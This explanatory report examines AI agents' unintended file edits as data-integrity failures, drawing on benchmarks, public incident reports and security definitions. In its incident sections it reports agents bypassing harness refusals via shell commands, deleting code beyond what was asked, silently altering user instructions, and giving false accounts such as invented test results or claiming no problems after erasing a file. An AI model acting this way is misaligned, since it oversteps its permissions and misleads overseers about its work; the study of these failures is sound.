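# Unintended Edits by AI Agents as Integrity Violations

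## What is an unintended edit, and what does security mean by integrity?

An unintended edit occurs when an AI agent changes data in a way its instruction did not call for. The agent has valid access to the data, and no attacker is involved. For example, someone asks an agent to reword one paragraph of a budget report, and the agent also changes a figure three pages later.

An unintended edit damages what computer security calls integrity, the goal that no person or program improperly changes or destroys data. Security researchers have spent decades developing models and tools to protect it. It is less clear whether these also work against an agent that is authorized to open the file but makes a mistake.

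### Agents, harnesses and tool calls

A large language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot read or change a file by itself. An *agent* is a language model with tools attached, such as a file editor, a database connection or a shell (the command line from which a user starts other programs). The model receives a description of each tool and uses one by writing a structured request, called a *tool call*. A separate, ordinary program called the *harness* carries out the call and returns the result to the model as text. The model then makes its next call, and this repeats until the task is finished or the user stops it.

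Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. They note that a single session can include hundreds of these rounds, and that an agent on the user's own machine has the user's privileges. Ordinary file permissions therefore do not separate the agent's writes from the user's.

Anthropic's *Text editor tool*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, walks through a small repair. A user mentions a syntax error in a Python file. The model emits a call to view the file, and the application, which plays the harness here, returns the text with line numbers. One line that should open a loop is missing its final colon. The model emits a second call containing the old line and the same line with the colon added. The application swaps one for the other and returns a message that it has replaced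 the text at exactly one location. The model then explains the change to the user.

The success message in that exchange shows that a replacement took place, but it would read the same if the new string had been wrong. The closing explanation is also text generated by the model, and it isn't based on a comparison of the file before and after the edit.

### Rewriting a file or patching it

Agents edit files in two main ways. In a whole-file rewrite, the model outputs the complete new contents and the harness overwrites the old file. In a targeted patch, the model outputs only the passage to change and its replacement, and the harness swaps them. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a tool for each, called Write and Edit, and according to Anthropic the model uses Edit for partial changes to an existing file. OpenAI's guide for its own models, *Apply Patch*, describes patches written as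 diffs (lists of lines to remove and add) and advises developers to steer the model towards small ones.

A rewrite puts the text that nobody wanted to change at risk, because the model generates all of it again, piece by piece, instead of copying it, and any piece can come out different. A patch avoids this because the model doesn't regenerate the rest of the file. *To Diff or Not to Diff* (2026), a study of editing formats for code, describes full regeneration as natural for language models, since it matches their training, but extremely redundant. *SWE-Edit* (2026), on the same problem, rates whole-file rewriting as robust for complex restructuring but costly and error-prone on long files.

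A rewrite can also destroy work that the model never saw. *REVGUARD* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent asked to change a paper's title. Before the agent finishes, a co-author revises another part of the same file. The agent then overwrites the file with its older copy, which has the new title but lacks the co-author's changes. The paper still compiles and has the title the user wanted.

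Patches can also introduce errors. If the search text occurs twice in the file, a simple tool changes the first occurrence, which may be the wrong one. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) tested this with 97 edits whose correct result was known beforehand, so the outcome did not depend on the model's skill. Search-and-replace failed on 11 of them, each time because the search text matched in more than one place. Claude Code's Edit tool guards against this by refusing a string that occurs more than once, unless the model explicitly asks to replace every occurrence. This check prevents ambiguity about where to make the change, but the replacement text can still contain a wrong number.

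Some jobs do not suit a patch. To split one file into several, an agent has to create new files and fill them, either by writing the contents out or by running a short program that moves the lines across. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how often models used each method. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, consists of editing tasks on real documents from 52 professional fields. With a basic harness, GPT-5.4 relied on running code for 45% of its edits and on writing files out for 49%, compared with 10% and 75% for the older GPT-4.1. Newer models have since replaced both, and the benchmark leaves out tasks that a short program could do alone, so the split in everyday work may well be different. Still, the models in these tests were writing out a good deal of text that should have stayed the same.

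### What integrity means in security

Security people usually name three goals together, which Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Data Integrity*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, call the three pillars of information security:

- Confidentiality: information does not reach people who should not have it.
- Integrity: no person or program improperly changes or destroys data.
- Availability: people who are entitled to the data can get at it when they need it.

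An unintended edit leaks nothing and usually leaves the file available, so if it violates any of the three properties, it violates integrity. Whether it does depends on the meaning of "improperly", and official definitions differ on what that word covers. In *Integrity in Automated Information Systems*, a report for the US National Computer Security Center, Mayfield, Roskos and colleagues (1991) gave up on a single definition and instead listed three aims, in what they believed was rising order of difficulty. A system should keep unauthorised users from modifying anything, keep data consistent both internally and with the outside world, and keep *authorised* users from making improper modifications. They thought no system could guarantee the last of these absolutely. An unintended edit by an agent with valid access doesn't violate the first aim, but it can violate the other two.

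### Permitted, asked for, correct

The word "integrity" covers three questions about an edit: whether the actor was permitted to make it, whether anyone asked for it, and whether the result is correct. People tend to answer them together because the answers mostly agree when the editor is a careful human. But any one of the answers can be "no" while the other two are "yes".

An agent can make the edit a user asked for and still break a rule. For example, a user asks an agent to update a phone number in a contacts file, forgetting that the harness has a rule against writing there. The harness refuses the edit, so the agent uses a shell command to enter the new number, which is correct. This example is invented, but Zhong and colleagues count 77 reports involving shell commands that bypassed the rules on a harness's built-in tools, including some that wrote to files after a refusal.

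Now suppose the agent is allowed to edit a contract freely, and a user tells it to change the delivery date. It changes the date and also corrects a misspelt surname in the signature block. Most users would probably be pleased with the correction, but it is still an unintended edit, and a reviewer who expects one changed line has no particular reason to look for a second. Other unintended edits can be far worse. In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, a user told an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all of the project's code.

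Correctness can also fail by itself. If a user misreads an invoice for 530 and tells the agent to record 350, the agent has permission and does exactly what the user asked, but the books are wrong.

An *authorised edit* stays within what the user asked for and permitted, so the answer to the first two questions is yes. The invoice entry was authorised, although it left the data wrong. A *valid edit* leaves the data correct, which is the third question. The surname correction was valid, but the user had not authorised it. Chen and colleagues draw a similar line, and they point out that a document that compiles has passed only a test of validity. They use "valid" somewhat more narrowly, for a result that meets its structural requirements and those of the task.

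Full correctness requires more than that, as the second aim of Mayfield and colleagues shows. A monthly summary has to agree with the transactions it summarises. Young's lecture slides, *The Clark-Wilson Model*, give a similar example for a bank, where the day's opening funds, plus deposits, minus withdrawals, should equal the closing funds. A program can test both of these from the records alone. But stock records also have to agree with the goods on the shelves, which a person or a sensor has to check. Agreement between a record and the thing it describes is called *external consistency*.

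### A ledger and four errors

One task in DELEGATE-52 starts from the real accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The model has to split the ledger into files by expense category and later merge them back into one. A smaller, invented ledger can show what can go wrong. It opens at 12,000, lists five payments totalling 5,000, and closes at 7,000.

| Payee | Payment for | Category | Amount |
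|---|---|---|---:|
| Alder Ltd | Leaflets | Supplies | 1,240 |
| Birch & Co | Paper | Supplies | 860 |
| Cedar Ltd | Room hire | Events | 1,500 |
| Dale & Sons | Chairs | Equipment | 900 |
| Elm Partners | Lunches | Events | 500 |

The user asks the agent to sort the payments into one file per category, and asks for nothing else. Here are four ways for the resulting files to be wrong, each taken separately:

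- **Error A.** The payment of 1,240 becomes 1,420.
- **Error B.** The payment of 1,240 becomes 1,420 and the payment of 860 becomes 680. The two still add up to 2,100, so the total of all five is still 5,000.
- **Error C.** Two payees change places. The room hire now stands under Elm Partners and the lunches under Cedar Ltd, with every amount as it was.
- **Error D.** The agent copies every entry faithfully, including the 900 for chairs. The chairs never arrived, and the original ledger records them as if they had.

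A, B and C are the agent's errors. It had permission to write the files, but nobody asked for a different amount or payee, and the results are wrong, so these edits are neither authorised nor valid. In D, the agent did what the user asked, but the record was false before the agent opened it. D is therefore a failure of external consistency that the agent passed along, not an unintended edit. The example includes D because someone who wants "integrity" for a ledger presumably wants the chairs it records to exist, and a method that stops A to C may do nothing to ensure that.

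A, B and C are also cases of *silent semantic corruption*, an unintended edit that alters meaning while the file still opens, parses and looks complete. The term includes "semantic" because the size of a change in the text is a poor guide to the damage. In Laban and colleagues' recipe example, rewriting 200 g of butter as 0.2 kg changes several characters but not the meaning, while changing 200 to 800 alters one digit and ruins the dish.

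These edits are "silent" because the job looks done when the agent finishes. The user sees three files with five payments between them, each in its proper category. A payment of 1,420 is as well-formed as one of 1,240, and the organisation does pay both of the swapped payees. A missing entry would be easier to notice, since it would leave four payments instead of five. Laban and colleagues found that weaker models mostly lose content, while most of the damage by the frontier models they tested was content that was still present but had become wrong.

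The messages that come back don't help either. The harness correctly confirms that it wrote the files. The agent's summary will most likely describe the sorting it was told to do, because a model that miscopies a digit usually gets no signal that it has. In 68% of the harmful cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. One agent reported "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. These cases are incidents that somebody noticed and thought worth posting, or attacks that researchers demonstrated, so the 68% is not an estimate for agents in general. Such a collection probably underrepresents errors such as B and C, which a user may not notice until the wrong firm gets a payment.

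## How often do AI agents make unintended edits?

AI agents often make unintended edits in tests, though the rate depends heavily on the model and the task. Most of the numbers come from tests in which researchers knew the right result beforehand, because everyday work rarely leaves a correct copy to compare with. In *WordInferBench*, Ding, Park and colleagues (2026) asked six agents to reformat one object in a Word document, and the rest of the document failed a check for changes in 9% to 44% of runs. In DELEGATE-52, where a model edits the same document twenty times, the three best models ended 19 to 29 points short of a perfect score.

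### Twenty edits that should cancel out

Laban and colleagues had no correct copy to compare against, so they paired every instruction with its inverse. In the Hack Club task, a model that splits and then merges the ledger without mistakes ends up with the original file, which can therefore serve as the answer key. Nearly any difference in meaning between the original and final files is an unintended edit. The exception is when the model skips the second instruction, because it has then failed to make a change the user wanted.

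The benchmark has 310 work environments across 52 professional domains, including Python code, crystallography, genealogy, music notation and recipes. Each environment contains a real document of a few thousand tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and five to ten pairs of instructions. It also contains distractor files, which cover the same topic but are irrelevant to the edits. For the ledger, these include a chart of accounts and the organisation's expense policy.

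A full test runs ten pairs in a row, which makes twenty interactions, and each one starts from whatever the previous one left behind. Every instruction goes to a fresh session with no memory of the earlier ones. After *k* interactions, Laban and colleagues compute a reconstruction score:

RS@*k* = sim(original document, document after *k*/2 round trips)

The function sim compares the meaning of the two documents and returns a score from 0 to 1, usually written as a percentage. It uses a separate parser for each domain, so changes that don't affect meaning don't lower the score.

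The 19 models in the main test worked without tools and wrote out the changed files themselves. By the end they had lost half of the content on average. These are the scores for six of them:

| Model | RS@2 | RS@10 | RS@20 | Chains with a large failure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
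| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

The last column gives the share of twenty-step chains in which at least one round trip cost 10 points or more.

Python was the only domain where most models did well. After twenty interactions, 17 of the 19 models still scored at least 98%, the threshold Laban and colleagues set for calling a model ready for delegated work. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached that threshold in only 11 of the 52 domains. In about 80% of all combinations of model and domain, the score fell by 20 points or more by the end. Models probably do better at Python because developers can train them by running their code automatically and rewarding them when the code works, which is harder to do with a recipe or an earnings statement.

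In single round trips with GPT 5.2, tasks that involved splitting and merging files or sorting items into classes also scored lower than tasks that changed text in one place. The correlations are weak (around −0.08) and come from one model, but the ledger task needs both of the harder operations.

### Missing content and wrong content

To separate missing content from wrong content, Laban and colleagues counted the elements in each document, such as ledger entries, before and after a round trip. They attributed any drop in the count to deletion and the rest of the loss to corruption. Deletion made up 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for the two Claude 4.6 models.

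If a model drops one entry and invents another, the count stays the same, so the method counts the whole loss as corruption. The models differed much less in a second analysis that labelled individual failures by type. Deletion accounted for 28% to 43% of failures, with GPT 4o at the high end. So even GPT 4o corrupted content more often than it deleted it, although each deletion may have lowered its score more. The contrast between weak and strong models is therefore less certain than the finding that strong models mostly corrupt content.

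### Rare large failures

In a typical chain, many round trips return the document almost intact, and then one lowers its score by 10 to 30 points or more. The averages make this loss look gradual. Laban and colleagues call a drop of at least 10 points in one round trip a critical failure. These failures account for about 80% of the total loss, and somewhat more for most models. Better models have fewer of them and have them later. With GPT 5.4, 45% of chains had none in twenty interactions.

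This helps to explain why the scores fell more slowly than a constant rate of loss would predict. GPT 5.4 kept 94.3% of the content in its first round trip. If it had kept 94.3% of what remained in each later one, its score after ten would have been 0.943¹⁰, or about 0.56, but it was 0.715. In its last round trip, it kept about 99% of what was left. Claude 4.6 Opus scored 0.73 after ten round trips, compared with a predicted 0.55.

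Part of the gap probably comes from averaging over documents that differ in how fragile they are. Suppose half of the documents survive every edit intact, and the other half keep 88.6% of their content in each round trip. The average after one round trip is 94.3%, the same as GPT 5.4's. After ten, the fragile half is down to about 30% and the other half is still intact, so the average is 65%, not the 56% expected if every document kept 94.3% each time. The data on critical failures are consistent with this explanation. In the first round trip, 13.9% of GPT 5.4's chains had a critical failure. At a constant rate, 78% of chains would have had at least one by the end, but only 55% did.

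Repetition probably explains some of the rest. Most environments have fewer than ten pairs of instructions, so later round trips reuse earlier pairs. In a separate test, Laban and colleagues repeated a single pair ten times, and GPT 5.4 ended at 87%, compared with 67% when it worked through a mix of pairs. An edit seems to do most of its damage the first few times it is made. The slowdown is therefore weak evidence that a model gets safer as it goes along, and a user who keeps giving an agent new kinds of work might not see a slowdown.

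Short trials are a poor guide to how models perform on long jobs. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were less than half a point apart after two interactions, but Kimi K2.5 was almost 16 points ahead after twenty. When Laban and colleagues extended the chains to 100 interactions for four models, the losses kept slowing but never stopped, and GPT 5.4 fell below 60%.

### Tools, longer files and distractors

Four GPT models did worse when Laban and colleagues gave them a basic harness with tools to read files, write files and run code. Their scores fell by 6 points on average, with GPT 5.4 dropping from 71.5% to 68.3% and GPT 4.1 from 49.5% to 40.4%. This is surprising, because a model with tools can patch a file or run a program instead of writing everything out again.

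The paper offers two explanations. The back-and-forth with the harness made the models read two to five times as much text, and models tend to do worse with long inputs. The tasks also required understanding the document, so a short program could rarely do the whole job. A harness built around small patches might protect the untouched text better, but the experiment did not test one.

Scores were lower on longer documents. In a version with five domains and no distractor files (files unrelated to the task), GPT 5.4's final score was 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of about 10,000. Each extra 1,000 tokens lowered the score by around 0.7 points after two interactions and 3.6 points after twenty. Removing distractor files raised GPT 5.4's score by only 0.4 points after two interactions, but by 6.3 points after twenty. A typical project folder contains many long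 files and many unrelated to the task.

### How far the numbers carry over

Three features of the benchmark make its scores hard to translate into a rate per edit. First, each round trip combines two edits, and the score measures only their combined effect. GPT 5.4's first score, 94.3%, could come from two edits that each kept about 97%, or from a perfect split followed by a bad merge. Second, a good score does not prove that the first edit was good, because a half-finished edit is easier to reverse, and the models carried out only part of the instruction in about one step in six. Third, every task has to be reversible, which rules out a lot of ordinary work, such as improving the style of a letter.

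The benchmark also puts agents under harsher conditions than a well-designed product would. *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a follow-up by Microsoft, whose researchers ran the study, describes the benchmark as a stress test with little human checking between steps. The post warns against treating the simple harness as typical of commercial systems, which can add verification loops and tools for particular file types. That is plausible, but the post doesn't measure how much those additions help.

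Strong models can pass text along quite faithfully when that is all they have to do. In *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), a strong model was told to preserve information while relaying it through six steps, and recall on questions about the content was still at least 97.3% afterwards. The study attributes the collapses seen elsewhere to weak models or to chains whose steps transform the content. DELEGATE-52 consists entirely of transformations, so its results apply more to an agent that reorganises a ledger than to one that forwards it.

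All 19 models also date from spring 2026 or earlier, and scores had been rising quickly. GPT 5.4 scored 71.5%, compared with 14.7% for GPT 4o, which is 16 months older. The models available in December 2026 would probably score higher. However, GPT-5.5, a slightly later model, still made errors of this type in the tests of *Just A Rather Very Intelligent Spoken Agent* (2026). When asked to download a PDF into a folder that already held a summary, it downloaded the PDF but overwrote the summary or otherwise failed to preserve it.

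### Fixes that change too much

DELEGATE-52 measures damage, but an agent can also change far more than the user wanted without breaking anything, as far as tests show. Programmers know this problem well because they have to read the changes.

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, took 400 short Python functions that came with tests, broke each one in one or two places, and asked models to repair them. Because they had planted the bugs, they knew the smallest possible repair for each function. Half of these minimal repairs changed a single token, and none touched more than two lines.

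Zhu and colleagues gave 20 frontier models a function with an off-by-one error. Correcting a single line was enough to pass all five tests. GPT-5.4's repair also passed them, but it deleted five lines and inserted 60, which checked the input, converted data types, handled missing values and resampled a curve. Among the models that passed the tests every time, the number of lines a model typically inserted ranged from 2 to 60.

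To measure this across all 400 functions, they compare three versions of each: the broken code *C*, the smallest repair *G* and the model's repair *M*. The distance *d* between two versions is the number of tokens one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. The excess is then

*E* = *d*(*M*, *C*) − *d*(*G*, *C*)

If a function of 80 tokens has one wrong token, the smallest repair has a distance of 1/80, or about 0.01. A model that replaces 17 tokens has a distance of 17/80, or about 0.21, so its excess is 0.20. The average excess over the 50 tested combinations of model and settings was 0.195.

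The researchers audited 100 repairs with a high excess and judged 82% of the clear cases unnecessary and the rest reasonable alternative fixes. The users in this experiment also may not have ruled out the extra changes. The prompt ended with "Fix and complete my function", which a model could take as permission to improve things.

A second version of the prompt removes most of that doubt, because it asks the model to keep as much of the original code as possible. With this instruction, the average excess fell to 0.131, and the share of repairs that passed the tests rose by 2.3 points. All 50 combinations improved. The excess for GPT-5.5 at its high reasoning setting fell from 0.299 to 0.159. The remaining excess is better evidence of unintended edits, since the user had now said not to make them, and it shows that the instruction did not prevent all of them. Chen and colleagues use a stricter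 approach, where software checks each edit against a contract before accepting it.

Models can fix bugs correctly without over-editing. Claude Opus 4.7 combined a high pass rate with small edits even without the extra sentence, while the excess of GPT-5.5 at high reasoning was more than four times as large. Longer reasoning helped some models and hurt others. Larger models in one family repaired more bugs but did not reliably make smaller edits. Reinforcement learning that rewarded small repairs reduced the excess to 0.050 on kinds of bugs that the training had not covered.

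The extra code matters even when the tests pass. A new input check might reject data that the old function accepted, and if no test covers that case, nobody finds out until the code rejects real data. The reviewer also has to read 60 lines when a one-line change would have been enough.

The newest models do something similar when they draft documents from scratch. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) gave 15 models 145 clear and lawful business requests, such as writing up negotiated payment terms, and counted how often they weakened or altered the instructions without mentioning it. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 42.8% of cases, Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, and the other 13 models combined in 5.8%. AlShikh challenged the Claude models over 65 of these changes, and in about three quarters of cases they admitted substituting their own judgement.

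An admission like that is itself generated text, so it is weak evidence of why the model made the change. The experiment also did not involve existing files. But softening a payment term is a different kind of error from miscopying a digit, and there is no obvious reason why a model that makes such changes in a draft would stop when it edits a contract. If it does not stop, more accurate copying would not remove the problem.

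### Collateral changes in Word documents

Ding and colleagues tested agents on tasks closer to ordinary office work than chains of edits or planted bugs. They took real Word documents, reset the formatting of one object in each, such as a table, heading or picture, and asked agents to restore it. Some instructions listed every change, some named another object to match, and others required the agent to work out the right format from the rest of the document. There were 280 documents with three instructions each, so every agent had 840 tasks.

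They scored the target object and the rest of the document separately. A run fails if the checker detects even one difference in the content or formatting of any other object it supports.

| Agent | Target fully correct | Rest of document preserved |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 60.2% | 90.6% |
| Claude Code (GLM 5.2) | 36.0% | 90.2% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 43.8% | 89.0% |
| Kimi CLI (Kimi K2.6) | 31.5% | 85.1% |
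| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 41.5% | 62.7% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 32.3% | 55.7% |

Even the best agent failed the preservation check in almost one run in ten, after a single edit to a single object. Common failures included changed wording, formatting that spread to unrelated objects, and changes to the structure of other parts of the document. A Word file is a compressed archive of XML files, and some agents unpacked it, edited the XML directly and repacked it. This can break references between parts of the document, after which Word may fail to open the file or discard changes without warning.

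The gap between the two Codex rows and the others is large, but its cause is unclear. Only the GPT models ran in Codex, OpenAI's harness, so the difference could come from the models, the harness or how they interact. GLM 5.2 ran in Claude Code, as the two Claude models did, and preserved documents about as well as they did despite coming from a different company. This suggests that the harness may play a part.

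The preservation rates use all 840 tasks as the denominator, so a run that produced no readable document presumably counts as a failure even if the agent changed nothing else. A high rate also doesn't show that an agent did the task, since an agent that did nothing would preserve the rest of the document perfectly. GLM 5.2 has one of the best preservation rates but got the target right in barely a third of its runs. The study gives no preservation rate for people, but theirs is probably below 100%, since moving a picture in Word can disturb the text around it.

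### What people report after something goes wrong

Tests measure how often agents fail at chosen tasks, but provide little information about the damage agents do in real use. A collection of 290 public reports by Zhong and colleagues provides some evidence of that damage. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 harnesses. Users filed 205 of them as issues on GitHub, the site where many programmers keep their code. The others come from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of software vulnerabilities.

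Not all of the reports describe unintended edits. Confirmed harm to somebody appears in 158, while 49 demonstrate an attack and 83 point out a weakness without showing any damage. Zhong and colleagues studied the consequences in the first two groups (207 reports) and left out reports with missing information when calculating each percentage.

Overwriting was the most common kind of harm, at 44%. Agents replaced source code with placeholders, emptied files, or replaced real data with generated data. Deletion followed at 39%. The remaining 17% were leaks of secrets such as passwords and keys, which violate confidentiality rather than integrity. In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on, for example to system settings or personal files.

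In 68% of the reports that reveal the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. In 21% it recognised the harm and apologised, and in 11% it gave a false account, for instance by making up test results or recovery steps. In 40% of the reports where the outcome is clear, users could not get everything back (23% were total losses and 17% were partial, such as work not yet saved to version control). Users recovered their files easily in another 31% and with considerable effort in the remaining 29%.

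#### Causes

Zhong and colleagues sorted the causes of all 290 reports by how the model, the harness and the user contributed. Many reports involve more than one of these, so the numbers overlap.

The model contributed to the failure in 168 reports. In 76 it pursued the wrong goal, as when a user asked it to archive files and it deleted them. In 50 it had the right goal but went too far, and in 27 it misused a tool. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory, because the shell uses that character as shorthand for it. In another 56 reports, agents did not follow an explicit instruction. In 28 of those, the harness had dropped the instruction when it shortened a long session to make room, which a better model would not fix by itself.

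The harness was a factor in 218 reports. This count may be the largest partly because many of the 83 weakness reports are complaints about guardrails. Besides the shell loophole, 52 reports involve filters that check a command's text instead of its effect. Such a filter can block the usual command for deleting files but miss the many other ways to delete them, including a line of Python. In 130 reports the rules were too rigid for the work. Loose rules let agents overwrite things they shouldn't have touched, and people switched the protection off when the rules were too tight. One user of the coding tool Cursor disabled its delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

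The user's approval was a factor in 105 reports. Most harnesses can ask for permission before a risky step, which can mean hundreds of requests in a long session. People get tired of them and start to approve everything without reading, which researchers call *approval fatigue*. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request did not contain enough information for a sensible decision. For example, one user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace a single word in a file, and the approval request showed a dense line of shell script that tested for the file, made the substitution and searched for the result. Zhong and colleagues propose a filesystem, YoloFS, that holds back an agent's changes and shows the user their actual effects at the end.

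#### Why silent errors are missing from the reports

Users can report only the errors they notice, so public reports can overstate the share of errors that are easy to notice. Suppose agents delete 100 files and put a wrong number in each of 900 others. If users notice half of the deletions but only one in a hundred of the wrong numbers, and report everything they notice, the public record will contain 50 deletions and 9 wrong numbers, making deletions about 85% of the reports even though they were only 10% of the errors.

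The real collection has the pattern one would expect from this kind of selection. In reports that reveal whether or when the user found out, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, 10% noticed it later, and 8% never noticed. The reports in that last group exist because security researchers wrote them, typically about stolen credentials. The reported harm is largely emptied, replaced and missing files, whereas the strongest models in DELEGATE-52 mostly corrupted content. The two sources also differ in their tasks and models, so selection may not explain the whole difference.

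Who files the reports adds to the bias. Programmers use version control, which shows them every changed line, and they are used to filing an issue when a tool goes wrong. A bookkeeper whose ledger comes back with 1,420 instead of 1,240 has neither habit. If the error turns up months later, it will look like a typing mistake by whoever kept the books.

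## Does an honest mistake count as a security violation?

An honest mistake by an agent is a security violation under some official definitions but not under others. In error A, the agent changes a payment of 1,240 to 1,420 while sorting the ledger. The ledger has lost integrity under definitions that describe the condition of the data. Under definitions that describe how a change came about, the answer can depend on whether "unauthorised" refers to the agent's access or to the change it made. Recording the outcome and the cause separately resolves much of the disagreement. Here, the outcome is that the ledger lost integrity, and the cause was not an attack. The cause still matters because it affects how strong a check has to be.

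### Official definitions

The U.S. Code defines integrity for federal agencies in *§ 3552. Definitions*. The best-known international definition appears in the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 27000, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*. NIST's online glossary collects definitions from many US publications, and two of them, one from 2015 and one from 2022 in NIST's *DI* entry, treat accidents differently. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) explains the terms for the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

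| Source | Wording | Does error A violate it? |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Code | Guarding against "improper" modification or destruction | Yes |
| ISO/IEC | "Property of accuracy and completeness" | Yes |
| NIST, 2015 wording | No alteration "in an unauthorized manner" | Unclear |
| NIST, 2022 wording | No change, destruction or loss "in an unauthorized or accidental manner" | Yes |
| EDPB, on the GDPR | No "unauthorised or accidental alteration of personal data" | Only if the payment is personal data |

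The US statute is less simple than its row suggests. It defines information security as protection from "unauthorized" modification, but it defines integrity, one of the goals of that protection, as guarding against "improper" modification. Error A is improper on any ordinary reading, but it may not be unauthorized, because the agent had permission to write the files. The statute's definition of an incident raises the same difficulty. An event qualifies if it jeopardises integrity "without lawful authority", or if it violates a law, a security policy or an acceptable use policy. An agency could therefore make Error A an incident by adopting a policy that forbids agents to change anything the task does not call for.

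The ISO/IEC wording covers whether an edit is valid but leaves out authority and intent, so its results differ from those of the others in other cases too. Error D violates it because the ledger records chairs that never arrived, even though the agent copied the entry faithfully. The agent's unrequested correction of the misspelt surname does not violate it, because the contract became more accurate. The edition that ISO/IEC published in July 2026 is no longer a terminology document and defines only the terms used in its own overview.

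In the 2015 wording, "in an unauthorized manner" could describe the access, in which case the agent did nothing wrong, or the change, in which case nobody authorised 1,420. The 2022 wording avoids this ambiguity by including accidents, but the older wording is still in use. According to NIST's glossary, the security rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, also uses the phrase "unauthorized manner". If a hospital agent miscopies a patient's dose, that is an accidental alteration in the GDPR's sense, but a lawyer could argue either way about whether it breaches the US rule.

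The GDPR protects only information about people, so error A in the invented ledger probably falls outside it, because Alder Ltd is a company. If the payee were a freelancer trading under her own name, the same wrong figure would alter personal data. An honest mistake of that kind may count as a breach, which the GDPR defines as "a breach of security leading to" the alteration. The UK's version in *Article 4 Definitions* has the same phrase. The EDPB notes that security incidents include internal processing that breaches security principles, as well as attacks from outside. One of those principles is protection against accidental damage, which the board says includes altered and corrupted data.

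### The case for calling it a violation

Security standards have long covered accidents. In the 1980s, the US Defense Department's criteria for trusted computers defined data integrity as data matching its source documents and not having been exposed to "accidental or malicious alteration or destruction". A glossary from ATIS, a US telecommunications standards body, still uses that wording. ISO/IEC's list of threats begins with human errors and also includes fraud, theft and sabotage. The third aim of Mayfield and colleagues was to keep authorised users from making improper changes, and Clark and Wilson designed their model of commercial data to protect against both fraud and error.

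These precedents make the label reasonable, but they don't show that security methods work well on mistakes. The field has never settled on the broad meaning, either. The ATIS glossary also gives a narrower one for formal security work, protection against *unauthorised* modification or destruction.

A second argument is that the harm is the same. If the organisation pays 1,420, it loses 180 whether an intruder or an agent changed the figure. The consequences after that are less alike. An intruder probably chose the payment for a reason, may still have access, and may have hidden other changes. After an agent's mistake, the place to look is the other files that agent handled, and there may be no reason to change any passwords.

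The practical argument is stronger than either of these. If the error is called an incident, someone has to log it, contain it and take charge of it. The EDPB's *Personal data breaches* says organisations must document breaches and report some of them to the authorities within 72 hours. A spreadsheet error has no such deadline, and often nobody in particular is responsible for it.

The drawback is the number of incidents this would create. An office that ran 100 editing jobs a day would open about nine incidents at the failure rate of the best agent in Ding and colleagues' Word tests. Its staff would probably start closing them unread, as users do with approval requests. An organisation could avoid this by reserving the full procedure for records where a wrong value does serious damage, such as payments and doses, and only logging errors in other records.

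### The case against

Permission to write in a ledger is not permission to write any number in it, so the objection that the agent had permission is weak. A bank clerk with access to every account still may not invent a balance. One older definition in the ATIS glossary explicitly includes protection against changing an object's contents "to unauthorized values". However, ordinary file permissions cannot enforce this limit. They control who may write to a file, not which values they write, so they do not prevent error A.

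Another objection is that other fields already deal with error. The dictionary of SNIA, a storage industry association, defines data integrity in two ways. The data security definition concerns alteration "in an unauthorized manner", and the data management definition concerns alteration "in an unintended manner, due to physical or logical events". Error A fits the second better.

That division works well for disks. A storage system checks that it returns the same bits a program wrote, but in error A the program wrote 1,420, so the check passes. Data quality rules, such as a test that the payments add up to 5,000, would catch error A but miss error B. Neither kind of check limits what an editor may change. A large part of security work is restricting changes and tracing who made them, so a team that treats the error as a reliability problem would probably still want to use security tools.

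The most serious objection is that security analysis assumes an adversary. Engineers who expect random faults can estimate how often a check will miss one. That estimate is worthless against someone who studies the check to find a way around it.

### Random faults and attackers

A checksum shows the difference. It is a short number that a program computes from the data and stores, so that it can compute the number again later and compare. Suppose the program multiplies the first digit of a payment by 1, the second by 2, and so on, and adds the results:

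- 1,240 gives 1×1 + 2×2 + 4×3 + 0×4 = 17
- 1,420 gives 1×1 + 4×2 + 2×3 + 0×4 = 15

The numbers differ, so the checksum catches the change, but a cruder check might miss it. A parity bit records only whether the number of ones in the binary data is odd or even, so it misses any change to an even number of bits, according to the glossary entry *data integrity service*. Going from 1,240 to 1,420 changes four bits, so parity misses it. Real checksums are much longer than one bit. If a fault scrambles the data at random, a good 32-bit checksum misses it about once in 4.3 billion (2³²) cases.

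An attacker can deliberately choose a change that the checksum doesn't detect. Someone who knows the digit formula can pick 9,400, which also gives 9×1 + 4×2 = 17. If the checksum is stored next to the data, the attacker can enter any amount and replace the checksum with a matching one, however long it is.

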